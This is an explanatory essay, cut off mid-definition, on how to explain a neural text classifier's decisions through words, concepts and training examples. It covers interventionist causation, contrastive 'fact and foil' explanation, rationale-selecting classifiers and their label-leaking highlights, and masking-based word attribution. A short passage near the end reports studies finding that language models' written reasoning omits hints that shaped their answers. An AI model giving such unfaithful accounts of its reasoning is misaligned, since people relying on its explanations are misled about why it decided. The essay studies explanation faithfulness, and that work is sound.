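# Words, concepts and training examples as explanations of a neural classifier's decision

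## Three kinds of factor and what it takes to intervene on them

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. It may sort emails into spam and not spam, or name the profession of the person a biography describes. In a neural classifier, a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights, often hundreds of millions of them, until its labels mostly agree with the labels in a large set of examples. People can't read the reasons for a label from the weights, so researchers have to work out its cause afterwards. They have looked for it in the words of the text, in a *concept* (a more abstract property that the text expresses, such as the gender of the person in the biography), and in the examples from which the network learned.

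### From text to label

The computation runs in a fixed order. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder, which makes up most of the network, turns the tokens into a *representation*, a vector h of internal activations. A last linear layer, a matrix W with one row for each class, multiplies h and so gives every class a score, its *logit*. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which yields probabilities that add up to one. For a text x:

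h = enc(x), logits = Wh, p = softmax(Wh)

The classifier chooses the class with the highest probability. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so it chooses the first class. No row of W stands for gender, and training does not set aside an entry of h for it. If the network uses gender, the information is somewhere in the pattern of activations.

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, study classifiers of this design on two tasks. One uses BIOS, a dataset of short biographies, each labelled with a profession and a binary gender. The classifier has to pick one of 27 professions from the text, without the gender label. The other task is natural language inference, in which the classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts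 it or leaves it open ("neutral"). In one pair, the premise has a nun photographing an interesting site and the hypothesis adds that she is outside. The dataset's label is neutral, since the site might be indoors, but the classifier predicted entailment. For each task, the researchers further trained RoBERTa-large, a language model already trained on general text. The resulting classifiers scored 87.52% on the BIOS test set and 90.1% on MultiNLI, a standard inference dataset.

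One BIOS biography, labeled paralegal, describes a woman who works as a Restitution Specialist, acts as liaison to a Victim Compensation Board and won recognition for helping victims get court-ordered restitution. Suppose a classifier that was not trained on this biography labels it correctly. The word "Restitution" might explain the prediction. The concept of gender, which the text expresses through "She", "her" and "Ms.", might also explain it, because roughly 90% of the paralegals in BIOS are women. So might a training example, such as the biography of another paralegal who worked on victims' claims.

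These answers are compatible. The other paralegal's biography may have taught the network to associate "Restitution" with the label, in which case the word and the training example are different points in the same causal chain. Jacovi and colleagues use the term *candidate factor space* for the set of all causal factors that could have led to the decision, and an explanation is a selection from that set. They name words or spans of the input (*highlights*), concepts and influential training examples as possible members. Their framework accepts any kind of factor whose presence someone can intervene on. It also allows mixed spaces, such as words alongside concepts, although their experiments cover only highlights and concepts, each separately.

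The choice of space matters because it comes before any measurement and limits what the explanation can contain. If the space contains only single words, gender can appear only as "She" or "Ms.", each with its own small share, and a reader may never notice that the shares belong together.

### Why correlation is not enough

Counting how often a factor occurs with a given prediction can't establish that the classifier relies on that factor. A classifier that is right nine times out of ten will reproduce most correlations in its data, whatever it relies on. Jacovi and colleagues report that in MultiNLI's development set, 61.0% of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis are labeled contradiction. The classifier predicts contradiction for 60.7% of the same pairs. This doesn't show that it treats "no" and "not" as signs of contradiction, because a perfect reader who attended only to meaning,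 and not to negation words as such, would also label 61% of these pairs contradiction.

The two cases differ in what happens when only the negation changes. This is the idea behind the interventionist account of causation, which Jacovi and colleagues take from the philosopher James Woodward. Woodward illustrates it with a barometer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Falling atmospheric pressure (Z) lowers the barometer's reading (X) and also brings on a storm (Y), so the reading predicts the storm. But moving the dial by hand, without regard to the pressure, doesn't change the probability of a storm. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, observing a reading x gives P(Y | X = x) ≠ P(Y), while setting it gives P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y).

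Not every hands-on change will do. An experimenter who checks the pressure before deciding where to put the dial will preserve the correlation, and a doctor who hands out a useless pill may still see patients recover because taking any pill cheers them up. Woodward therefore places four conditions on an intervention I that changes X in order to test its effect on Y:

1. I alone fixes the value of X, cutting X off from its usual causes.
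2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. The useless pill breaks this condition.
3. Nothing that affects Y by such a route is a cause of I. The experimenter who consults the pressure breaks this one.
4. I leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from those on the path from X to Y.

The effect of X on Y in circumstances B is then the value Y would take if an intervention set X to x, minus the value Y would take if an intervention set X to x′ instead. If the outcome is random, the effect is the same difference between expected values of Y.

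Critics have called the account circular because it defines causation in causal terms. Woodward grants that it does not reduce causation to anything non-causal. He replies that one can check the conditions on I without already knowing whether X causes Y, and that otherwise nobody could learn anything from experiments. That reply seems sufficient for explaining classifiers, since testing whether a pronoun changed a probability does not require a non-causal definition of causation.

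A classifier is easier to experiment on than storms or patients. In *Making a Difference*, a philosophical essay on explanation, Lipton notes that a controlled experiment is a substitute for the comparison people would like to make, between one instance and the same instance without the effect. Doctors cannot both treat and not treat the same patient at the same moment, so they compare two similar patients. But anyone with access to a classifier can run the same biography through it twice, once as written and once with a change.

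### Four questions for any method

Applied to classifiers, Woodward's account suggests four questions. What does the method change? What value does it set that to? What else changes along with it? Is the model's behaviour after the change still evidence about the original model?

The question about what changes comes from his first condition, because a method that claims to act on gender should actually control gender. The question about the value comes from his definition of an effect, which requires a second setting to compare with. The question about side effects comes from the placebo problem and the fourth condition. The last question is closer to Pearl's version of the theory, where an intervention has to leave every other mechanism in the system undisturbed. In a trained classifier the mechanism is the set of weights, and a method can fail to test the trained mechanism in two ways.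 It may change the weights, or it may keep them but give the network input that does not resemble the training data and so is not *in distribution*. In the second case the output still comes from the network, but training never shaped the network's response to such inputs, so the probability may fall because the text is odd and not because the factor is gone.

**Words.** A word is the easiest factor to control, since a program can replace "She" with "He" and change nothing else. Removing a word is harder. Deleting "She" leaves a sentence without a subject and moves every later token one place forward. Replacing it with "This person" keeps the grammar but adds two words with associations of their own. Jacovi and colleagues used a "mask" token, a placeholder that appeared constantly in RoBERTa's general training, to keep the altered text in distribution. But the mask is still an input, and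 the encoder computes something from it. If the mask itself shifts the prediction, the experiment mixes that effect with the effect of removing the word. There is no natural way to represent a missing word, so every result about one depends on the method chosen.

**Concepts.** A program has no token or activation that it could switch from female to male, so a method has to change something else and argue that the concept changed with it. This difficulty is older than neural networks. According to Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, several statisticians, including Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, have held that causal claims about gender or race lack a clear meaning because nobody has a clear idea of what manipulating gender or race would involve. Woodward also describes cases in which "manipulating" a cause could mean several things with different results.

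For a classifier, part of this worry goes away, because the method only has to change what the text conveys about the woman's gender, not her gender itself. The ambiguity remains, however. A male version of the paralegal's biography might swap only the pronouns and the title. It might also change the first name, if there were one, or describe the work the way people tend to describe men's work. Each of these is a different intervention, and the classifier may respond differently to each.

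The alternative is to leave the text alone and edit h. Jacovi and colleagues do this for gender by removing from h, step by step, the directions that a linear classifier could use to predict it. They note that this removes only linearly encoded information. If the prediction does not change, they can conclude that the last layer did not use the concept, but earlier layers may have used it. Woodward distinguishes between setting a variable by fiat, which is always possible in an equation, and changing it in a way that somebody can coherently describe. Editing h is setting by fiat. A program can write any vector into h, including vectors that no biography in any language would produce, which raises again, more acutely, the question of whether the network's behaviour is still informative.

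**Training examples.** The absence of a training example does have a fixed meaning. The training set without the other paralegal's biography is a definite object, and the text to be explained is unchanged. But removing the example means retraining the classifier on the smaller set, which produces different weights and may slightly change its answers to biographies of surgeons and poets as well. The change in the prediction after retraining is the *leave-one-out effect* of the example. It is a valid causal quantity, but it describes the training procedure as much as the network whose decision needed explaining. Training also usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so even two runs on identical data can produce different predictions. Retraining for every example would take a great deal of computation, so influence functions try to estimate the effect without retraining.

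Each of the three kinds of factor presents a different difficulty. For words, it is choosing what value to substitute; for concepts, it is knowing what the method really changed; and for training examples, it is knowing whether the behaviour still belongs to the original model. A method that handles one difficulty well often handles another badly. For example, rewriting a whole biography keeps the text natural but changes many things at once, while masking one token changes a single thing but may leave the text strange.

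### Removing a factor and replacing it

Most of the interventions in Jacovi and colleagues' experiments are *amnesic*, meaning that they remove a factor without replacing it. Examples include masking the pronoun and removing all gender information from h. A replacement intervention substitutes another value, such as "He" for "She", or the label attorney for the label paralegal on a training example. Both kinds produce a *counterfactual*, an altered input, internal state or training set to compare with the real one, but they are used to answer different questions.

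Suppose the classifier gives "paralegal" a probability of 0.90 when the text contains "She", 0.85 when the pronoun is masked and 0.60 when it is "He". The effect of the pronoun is then 0.05 if we remove it and 0.30 if we replace it. Both numbers are correct, but the first compares a female pronoun with an unknown one and the second compares it with a male one. Anyone worried about discrimination will probably want the second. On Woodward's definition, "She" has an effect only in comparison with some other value. The word "removal" is therefore slightly misleading, because it makes it harder to notice that "She" is still being compared with something, namely the mask.

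*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) makes the same point about size with an example. Someone believes that an insect is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If told that it has three wings, she will assume it lost one and keep her belief, but if told that it has two, she may decide it is a fly. The effect of changing the number of wings therefore depends on the new number. She would accept that the creature is a spider only if it had both eight legs and no wings, so a test that varied only the legs or only the wings would never lead her to that answer.

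The paralegal's biography has the reverse problem. "She" and "Ms." both indicate that the subject is a woman. If either word is enough for the network, masking just one changes nothing, and a method that masks words one at a time will assign gender no influence. Masking both would reveal the influence, but someone first has to think of grouping them. This is perhaps the best practical reason to include concepts among the candidate factors, since a concept is a hypothesis about which small changes belong together.

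### Choosing a few causes among many

If interventions show that forty words, two concepts and a hundred training examples all made some difference to a decision, a complete list of them would be true but nearly useless. Choosing which causes to give is usually called causal selection, after Germund Hesslow's 1988 chapter *The Problem of Causal Selection*. Jacovi and colleagues cite the chapter for the point that a full causal chain burdens both the explainer and the listener. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of more than 250 social science publications, reports that people rarely expect a complete cause and instead select one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number.

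Lipton asks how we choose which of an event's causes to cite as its explanation. Oxygen and a spark both caused the fire, but normally only the spark explains it. A farmer in India may blame a famine on the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for failing to store food. Lipton suggests that they are answering different questions. The drought explains why there is famine in India this year and not in other years, and the failure to store food may explain why there is famine in India and not in other countries. On this view, most why-questions have the form "Why P rather than Q?" P is called the *fact* and Q the *foil*, terms that computer scientists have adopted. For a classifier, the fact is the class the model chose and the foil is another class from its list.

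A good answer cites something that made the difference between the fact and the foil. If David Lewis was invited to both Monash and Oxford, his invitation to Monash does not explain why he went there rather than to Oxford, although it was one of the causes of his going. Similarly, "restitution" helps to explain why the biography was labelled paralegal rather than surgeon, but it may not explain why it was labelled paralegal rather than attorney. If the word supports both legal professions equally, the pronoun or the word "Specialist" could have made the difference. Jacovi and colleagues base their method on this observation, using a measure that compares the probability of the fact with that of a single foil before and after an intervention.

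Lipton admits that his account works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as a country with a famine and one without. It has trouble with questions like why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, because there is only one thermometer and it did only one thing. A classifier's decision poses the same problem, since one biography received one label. But an intervention can supply the missing case by producing a second version of the biography and a second output.

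Choosing a foil can still leave several causes that made a difference, and among these people tend to pick the unusual one. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* discusses experiments by Icard and colleagues in which two events are both necessary for an outcome. In one story, a secretary cannot take an important message because a faculty member and a staff member have both taken pens from the desk. Participants rate the faculty member's action as more of a cause, because staff are allowed to take pens but faculty are not. When either event would have been enough alone, people favour the normal one instead. Woodward thinks these preferences deserve a theory because they are regular and often useful, whereas David Lewis thought them too unprincipled. Picking out the unusual factor may tell the listener which cause would be the best one to act on. Someone repairing a classifier has much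 the same interest, and could reasonably single out a mislabelled training example over a thousand ordinary ones that contributed just as much.

Miller rightly separates finding causes from selecting among them. He supposes that a system explaining its own decision can go straight to selecting, because it is certain of the causes. That may have been fair for older systems that followed explicit rules, but it does not hold for a neural classifier, where the causes are unknown. An explanation of a classifier's decision can be short, contrastive and satisfying without being *faithful*, that is, without reporting what caused the decision.

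Cimpian and Salomon argue that people explain things by inherent features more readily than by history, a bias that Miller's survey covers. People asked why they find spiders frightening, for example, are more likely to mention the legs than their parents' fear of spiders, even though fear of spiders runs in families. A word in a biography is in view, like the spider's legs, while a training example is part of the classifier's history, like the parents' fear. Cimpian and Salomon were writing about everyday explanation, so applying their claim to classifiers is a guess. If it holds, readers will tend to prefer an explanation in words to one in training examples, even when the training example had the larger effect.

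## Classifiers that first select the words they will use

One way to find out which words a classifier relied on is to limit the words it receives. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) built a classifier that discards most of a text before making a prediction and shows the user the remaining words. These words are the highlight, which Lei and colleagues call a rationale. A discarded word can affect the prediction only by influencing which words are kept, and most of the later debate concerns this influence.

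### A generator and an encoder

The classifier consists of two networks trained together. The *generator* reads the whole text x and assigns each word a probability of selection. A random draw with that probability then determines whether word t is kept (z_t = 1) or dropped (z_t = 0). The *encoder*, which later papers usually call the predictor, makes the prediction from the selected words alone. In the simpler version, the draws are independent given the text. In the other version, each draw also depends on the earlier ones, which makes it easier to select whole phrases.

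The training data contain texts and labels but no marked words, so the cost function has to do all the guiding:

cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second counts the selected words, and the third counts the places where a selected word borders an unselected one. λ₁ and λ₂ weight these two penalties. In their main test of the highlights, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. Selecting the second, third and fourth words of a six-word text then adds a penalty of 3λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 7λ₁, while selecting the second, fourth and sixth adds 3λ₁ + 5λ₂ = 13λ₁. The highlight should therefore be short and consist mostly of phrases.

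Training the generator takes a trick. Ordinary training nudges each weight in whichever direction lowers the cost, but a word is either in or out, and a tiny change in the generator's weights usually leaves the selection exactly as it was. The cost has no slope to follow. Lei and colleagues instead minimise the *expected* cost over the generator's random draws, which does change smoothly, because the probabilities do. Computing it exactly would mean trying every possible selection, and a review of average length (145 words) has more than 10⁴³ of them. But since the derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p, the slope is itself an average over draws:

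∂E[cost] / ∂θ = E[ cost(z, x, y) · ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ ]

where θ stands for the generator's weights. The program draws a few selections, measures what each one costs, multiplies that cost by the direction that would make the selection more likely, and averages. It then moves the weights the opposite way, so expensive selections lose more probability than cheap ones.

Suppose the generator selects a word with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.02 with the word and 0.10 without it. If s is the score that the generator turns into this probability, the derivative of log p with respect to s is +0.5 when the word is selected and −0.5 when it isn't. The average of the loss times this derivative is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.5 = −0.02. This average is the slope of the expected loss with respect to s. Because it is negative, the update raises s, and the generator becomes more likely to select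 the word. This is the REINFORCE method from reinforcement learning. It needs no marked words, but slope estimates from a few draws are noisy.

### The beer-review test

Lei and colleagues tried the method on BeerAdvocate, a collection of about 1.5 million beer reviews whose writers also rated each beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste. These ratings are correlated (63.5% on average), so a network could predict the appearance rating quite well from remarks about smell. To reduce this problem, the researchers trained a separate model for each aspect on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings diverged more. They tested the models on 994 reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about.

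They compared the highlights with those of two other models. The attention model computes a weight for each word and uses the weights to average the activations. Its highlight consists of the words with the largest weights. The support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier, scores single words and pairs of words. All three models highlighted about 13 or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for the other aspects.

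| Precision of the highlight | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and encoder | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Attention model | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| SVM | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |

Precision here is the share of highlighted words that lie in a sentence about the right aspect, according to the human labels. Any word in the sentence counts, even "the", so a program that picked words at random from the correct sentence would score 100%. The figures therefore measure how well the program agrees with people about where an aspect is discussed, not how much the highlighted words affect its prediction. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* that the test is also fairly easy, because a review often covers each aspect in one sentence with a clear opinion.

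### What the design guarantees

If we hold the selection fixed and change an unselected word, the encoder's input stays the same, so its output does too. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls this guarantee "certification of exclusion". Attention weights give no such guarantee. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) explains that the activations at one word's position in a modern network can carry information from every other word, so a large weight on a position does not show that the word there mattered. The guarantee holds only if the encoder receives the selected words themselves, not the generator's activations for them.

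The guarantee that unselected words don't affect the label also depends on holding the selection fixed, which nobody does in ordinary use. When a word in the text changes, the generator runs again and may select different words, so an unselected word can have a large effect on the label even though it has no direct effect on the encoder.

### A comma that means "positive"

If every review in the data has one comma and one full stop, as in the positive review "Dark, with a thick head." and the negative review "Dark, with no head.", punctuation carries no information about the rating. But the generator has access to the whole text, and training could lead it to select only the comma when the review is positive and only the full stop when it is negative. The encoder would then learn that a comma means "positive" and a full stop means "negative", and it would always be right.

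The cost function does not discourage this. Selecting a comma in mid-sentence adds λ₁ + 2λ₂ = 5λ₁ to the cost, the same as selecting "thick" and less than the 6λ₁ for "thick head". The prediction error is zero in all three cases.

Replacing "a thick" with "no" in the positive review makes the generator select the full stop instead of the comma, which flips the label. Neither highlight contains the words that made the difference. Yet each is accurate in a narrow sense, because the punctuation mark was all the encoder received. Liu and colleagues note that P(positive | comma) = P(positive) in the data, but among the snippets that a particular generator g selects, P(positive | comma, g) can be anything up to 1. The selection itself creates the correlation, so a clean dataset does not prevent it.

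Yu and colleagues call this failure *degeneration* and tested for it by training Lei and colleagues' model on sentences about appearance only, with strict limits on the length of the highlight. The model mostly highlighted colour words, such as "dark-brown/black color" in a positive review and "yellow" in a negative one. Most appearance reviews open with the colour, so the two networks could use some colour words to signal "positive" and others to signal "negative". Accuracy on held-out reviews was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model given the full text, which suggests that this use of colour words did not carry over well to new reviews. The evidence for degeneration is not clear-cut, though, because some drinkers may prefer darker beers.

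Liu and colleagues show a positive review in which the highlight is a single full stop, an example they admit they cherry-picked. They also trained an encoder on a random 10% of each text. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while an encoder trained on full texts scored only about 58% on the same fragments. They take this as a sign that encoders readily learn from irrelevant patterns. That seems right, but the experiment looks more like memorisation than a code between two networks, because the accuracy did not carry over to validation data and a generator that selects at random has no label to pass on.

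### Jacovi and Goldberg's diagnosis

Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call highlights like the comma *Trojan explanations* because they carry information in a way the user would not expect. A highlight may encode the label in the positions of the selected words, whatever the words are. It may also use an arbitrary mapping from tokens to labels, as with the comma, or leave out anything that points to another class.

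Jacovi and Goldberg tested for the first kind by training a separate network to guess the classifier's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For Lei and colleagues' model, it guessed correctly 69.1% of the time on IMDB film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% on AG News, a dataset with four news topics, where chance is 25%. They add that this does not prove that the encoder uses the positions. If reviewers tend to put complaints at the end, a generator that simply selects real complaints will produce the same pattern.

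The other main failure they describe, the *dominant selector*, is probably harder to catch than a highlighted comma, which at least looks suspicious. They imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the writer was disappointed that it was so short. Suppose that in the training data "Iran" predicts negative reviews even more reliably than "disappointed" does, and that the generator has learned to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid citing "Iran". The generator may then select "disappointed" only when "Iran" already points to a negative label. The user sees a sensible highlight and a matching prediction, although replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction.

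Jacovi and Goldberg trace both failures to what people assume about a highlight. People may take it as a summary that was chosen first and that the decision was based on, or as evidence chosen afterwards to support the decision. A classifier that selects and then predicts guarantees neither, because the generator's selection may already depend on an implicit decision of its own. In that case, the classifier actually predicts, selects and predicts again, and the second prediction only repeats the first.

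They conclude that the usual definition of faithfulness is incomplete, since these highlights satisfy it. One could also say that the definition has been applied only to the encoder, which is half of the classifier. The comma caused the encoder's output, but the generator, which is also part of the classifier, selected the comma because of "thick". A highlight that leaves out "thick" shows only the last step in the causal chain and omits the one the user was asking about.

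### Attempts at repair

Yu and colleagues' remedy is to monitor the discarded words. They add a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from everything the generator left out. If L_p is the encoder's loss and L_c the complement predictor's, the generator pays an extra penalty of

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

which disappears only when the leftover words predict the label worse than the highlight does, by a margin of at least h. In the beer example the leftovers still include "thick", so the complement predictor does well and the generator pays. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to select "thick".

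The clearest evidence that a complement predictor helps comes from a generator that Yu and colleagues gave an extra input, the label that a full-text classifier would predict. With this input, the generator can very easily learn a code that signals the label through its choice of words. When the highlight could contain 10% of the words, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1%, but precision against human annotations fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. Adding the complement predictor brought precision back to 85.7% and lowered accuracy by only one point. The improvement was smaller in Lei and colleagues' original design. On the reviews about appearance alone, a network could still predict the label from the unselected words 73.2% of the time, compared with 74.6% without the complement predictor.

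The complement predictor addresses part of the diagnosed problem. It should lead the generator to include "Iran" in the highlight, because leaving it out would make the label predictable from the remaining words. But it only makes the generator include informative words, and cannot make the encoder use them. A highlight of "thick" plus the comma meets the complement predictor's requirement, yet the encoder may still attend only to the comma. The length penalty only slightly discourages including the comma.

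Jain and colleagues remove the joint training, which is what allows the two networks to settle on a code. Their method, FRESH, has three stages:

1. A support model learns the task from full texts.
2. An extractor scores the words by the support model's attention weights or gradients (how strongly its output responds to each word) and keeps either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous span.
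3. A new classifier learns the task from the extracted words alone.

The support model finishes training before the final classifier exists, so training doesn't reward it for encoding the label in its selections. Training is also more stable than with Lei and colleagues' model, one variant of which had F1 scores between 0.47 and 0.84 over five random starts on a set of film-review sentences. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) The best variant of each method scored as follows.

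| Task | Words kept | Full text | Joint training | Separate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Topic of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Findings of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Correctness of an answer | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Separate training reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it. When Jacovi and Goldberg ran their position test on FRESH, the network guessed 54.2% of the decisions correctly on IMDB and 35.4% on AG News, which is lower than for joint training but still above chance. Some leakage is expected because the support model has processed the whole text and learned the labels, so the label it favours can affect which words get high scores. Attention might land on a comma if the activations there carry information about "thick". The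 final classifier would then learn to use the comma, although training didn't reward any network for putting a code there. Jain and colleagues say that their method cannot explain why it selected a particular highlight.

Liu and colleagues look for the code directly by training an attacker, a network that selects words from each review to make the encoder give the wrong label. If a comma means "positive", the attacker only has to select a comma from a negative review. The encoder then learns to give both labels equal probability when it sees the attacker's selections, so the comma no longer indicates a label. Attacks succeeded at a high rate on the unrepaired model and about half the time on the repaired one. The overlap between the repaired model's selected words and those people had marked improved in all nine beer settings, by 0.9 to 9.0 F1 points.

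A successful attack does not necessarily mean there was a code, because many favourable reviews contain a real complaint that the attacker can select. Overlap with human marks still measures agreement, as the 2016 precision figures did. The repair probably would not help much with "Iran" either, since "disappointed" is a good sign of a negative review and the encoder is right to respond to it. Larger encoders may not help. Liu and colleagues' best-performing combination scored 57.7 on appearance with small recurrent networks and 33.6 with BERT, a pretrained language model, when both highlighted about a tenth of the text.

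### Selection with and by language models

Papers on newer versions of the design often repeat the original claim. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the two-network arrangement as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification, and *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) describes it as a guarantee of faithfulness. Both descriptions are true of the encoder, but the generator needs a separate argument. *Learn from A Rationalist* also addresses a practical "chicken and egg" problem, in which the generator needs useful feedback from a competent encoder, and the encoder needs sensible selections to become competent. It trains a small model to imitate a larger model's selections. This may well make training easier, but if the larger model's selections contain a code, the small model will presumably learn it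 too.

The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the approach with a scan report in which the highlighted words support a correct diagnosis of Crohn's disease. A doctor would naturally take those words as the grounds for the diagnosis, but could not tell from them alone whether the generator had already determined the diagnosis on other grounds.

One can also skip the special design and ask a large language model to mark the relevant words. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (2025) reports tests of this with openly available models. The models had to either highlight the most important parts of the premise or black out everything in it that entails or contradicts the hypothesis. At best, 30% of the spans were exact matches and the average overlap was about 70%. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, their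 small trained selectors did about as well as llama-3.1-8b-instruct, a general-purpose model that is small by the standards of 2026.

If the same language model gives both the answer and the highlight, there is no longer even a guarantee that the answer didn't depend on unhighlighted words, because the model had the whole text when it produced the answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews work by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, which found that models' written reasoning often leaves out hints that influenced their answers. Those studies tested free text, so I am extrapolating to highlights, but I see no reason why highlights would be more reliable.

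Passing the language model's highlight to a separate classifier would again limit the classifier to the highlighted words, but those words would again come from a generator that has processed the whole text. A partial solution is to hide the question from the generator. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that its highlight could then count as a genuine summary, but they knew of no model in 2021 that met this condition. A language model asked only to shorten a review would come closer, although even a good summary may omit a detail that a later question needs.

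### Predicting before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg's own proposal reverses the order. A classifier first labels the full text. A selector then looks for a highlight that gets the same label when the classifier is given only that highlight. No code in the highlight can have determined the label, because the label came first. The method also does not reduce accuracy, whereas by their count Lei and colleagues' design had increased the error rate by 7% to 160% compared with similar full-text classifiers.

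The check shows that the highlight is enough to produce the label, but not that the highlighted words were what mattered when the classifier had the whole text. In a long review with both praise and complaints, the word "nice" could pass the check for a positive label and explain almost nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that the selector needs a further standard for choosing meaningful evidence. The classifier must also handle fragments of text, so Jacovi and Goldberg include randomly masked texts in its training. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) likewise extracts highlights after the prediction, with the aim of making them both faithful to the classifier and similar to those people choose.

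## Masking words in a trained classifier

Most classifiers that need explaining have no generator. They take in the whole text, and nobody designed them with explanation in mind. The simplest way to test the words is to run such a classifier on the text with and without one of them and compare the two probabilities of the class it chose. For a text x with predicted class y, the effect of word i is

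effect(i) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without word i)

A text of n words takes n + 1 runs of the classifier. A negative effect means that the word counted against the class. Many papers call this procedure leave-one-out. Masking a word requires no retraining, unlike leaving out a training example, so the result describes the same classifier whose decision is being explained.

### What takes the word's place

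"x without word i" can mean several different texts, and the choice among them can change the result considerably. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a sentence from a film review, "It's also, clearly, great fun." The paper's classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token (filler that programs use to bring texts to equal length) lowers the probability to 0.890. The odds of "positive" fall from about 47 to 1 to about 8 to 1, so by this test the comma multiplied them almost sixfold. But replacing the comma with the word "a" gives a probability of 0.977, so the padding token, rather than the loss of the comma, seems to have caused most of the drop.

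Kim and colleagues therefore average over the words that could plausibly fill the gap:

p(y | x without word i) = Σ_w p(y | x with w in place i) · p(w | rest of x)

BERT supplies the second factor, since its general training included guessing masked words. In the comma's place, it gives "a" a likelihood of 0.009 and "not" a likelihood of 0.002. "Not" would reduce the probability of "positive" to 0.457, but its likelihood is so low that it lowers the average by only about 0.001. The full sum takes 30,522 runs for each word, one for every token in BERT's vocabulary. Skipping tokens with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 reduces this to 791 runs on average, and the scores hardly change.

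The averaged scores look more sensible. Words that people had tagged as neutral received an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when a zero replaced the word. But the averaged scores measure something slightly different, because averaging is a replacement intervention with many replacements at once. It compares a word with what the writer might have put there. In a review that calls a film a bit disappointing, "bit" counts *against* the negative label because the likely alternatives include stronger words such as "very".

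The score also depends on the second model. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, although the classifier had not changed. The average can also understate the effect of a word that is easy to predict from its context. In the paralegal's biography, "her" and "Ms." make it nearly certain that a masked pronoun is "She". Almost all the weight in the sum then goes to the original text, and the pronoun's measured effect is close to zero even if the classifier relies on it heavily.

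Hase, Xie and Bansal compared five stand-ins for removed tokens in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on SNLI, an inference dataset, and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, with ten random starts each. Then they removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy with each stand-in. Every stand-in replaced the same tokens, so they took a larger drop in accuracy as a sign that the input was less like the training data.

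| Stand-in | What the network receives | Accuracy compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The full text, with a setting that stops the network from using the removed positions | Among the best two |
| Mask token | A placeholder that BERT and RoBERTa know from general training | Among the best two |
| Deletion | A shorter text | Up to 4.72 points lower (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the word's vector | Up to 10.45 points lower (BERT, SST-2) |
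| Average over likely words | Many complete texts, weighted by likelihood | Often more than 10 points lower |

The last row conflicts with Kim and colleagues' results. They did not test the mask token because it never appears when a classifier is trained on its task, whereas Jacovi and colleagues rely on it because it appears so often in pretraining. Part of the conflict may come from the measure. If half the words in a review are missing, BERT can fill the gaps with fluent text that has the opposite sentiment. The classifier then gets the label wrong because the review has changed, not necessarily because the input is unusual. The two experiments also differ in scale, since Kim and colleagues mostly replaced one word at a time. The mask token or attention mask seems safer for heavy masking, but the choice is less clear for a single word.

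### Scoring a whole highlight

Masking can also test a highlight that came from somewhere else, such as attention weights. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence, define two scores for a highlight r:

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r alone)

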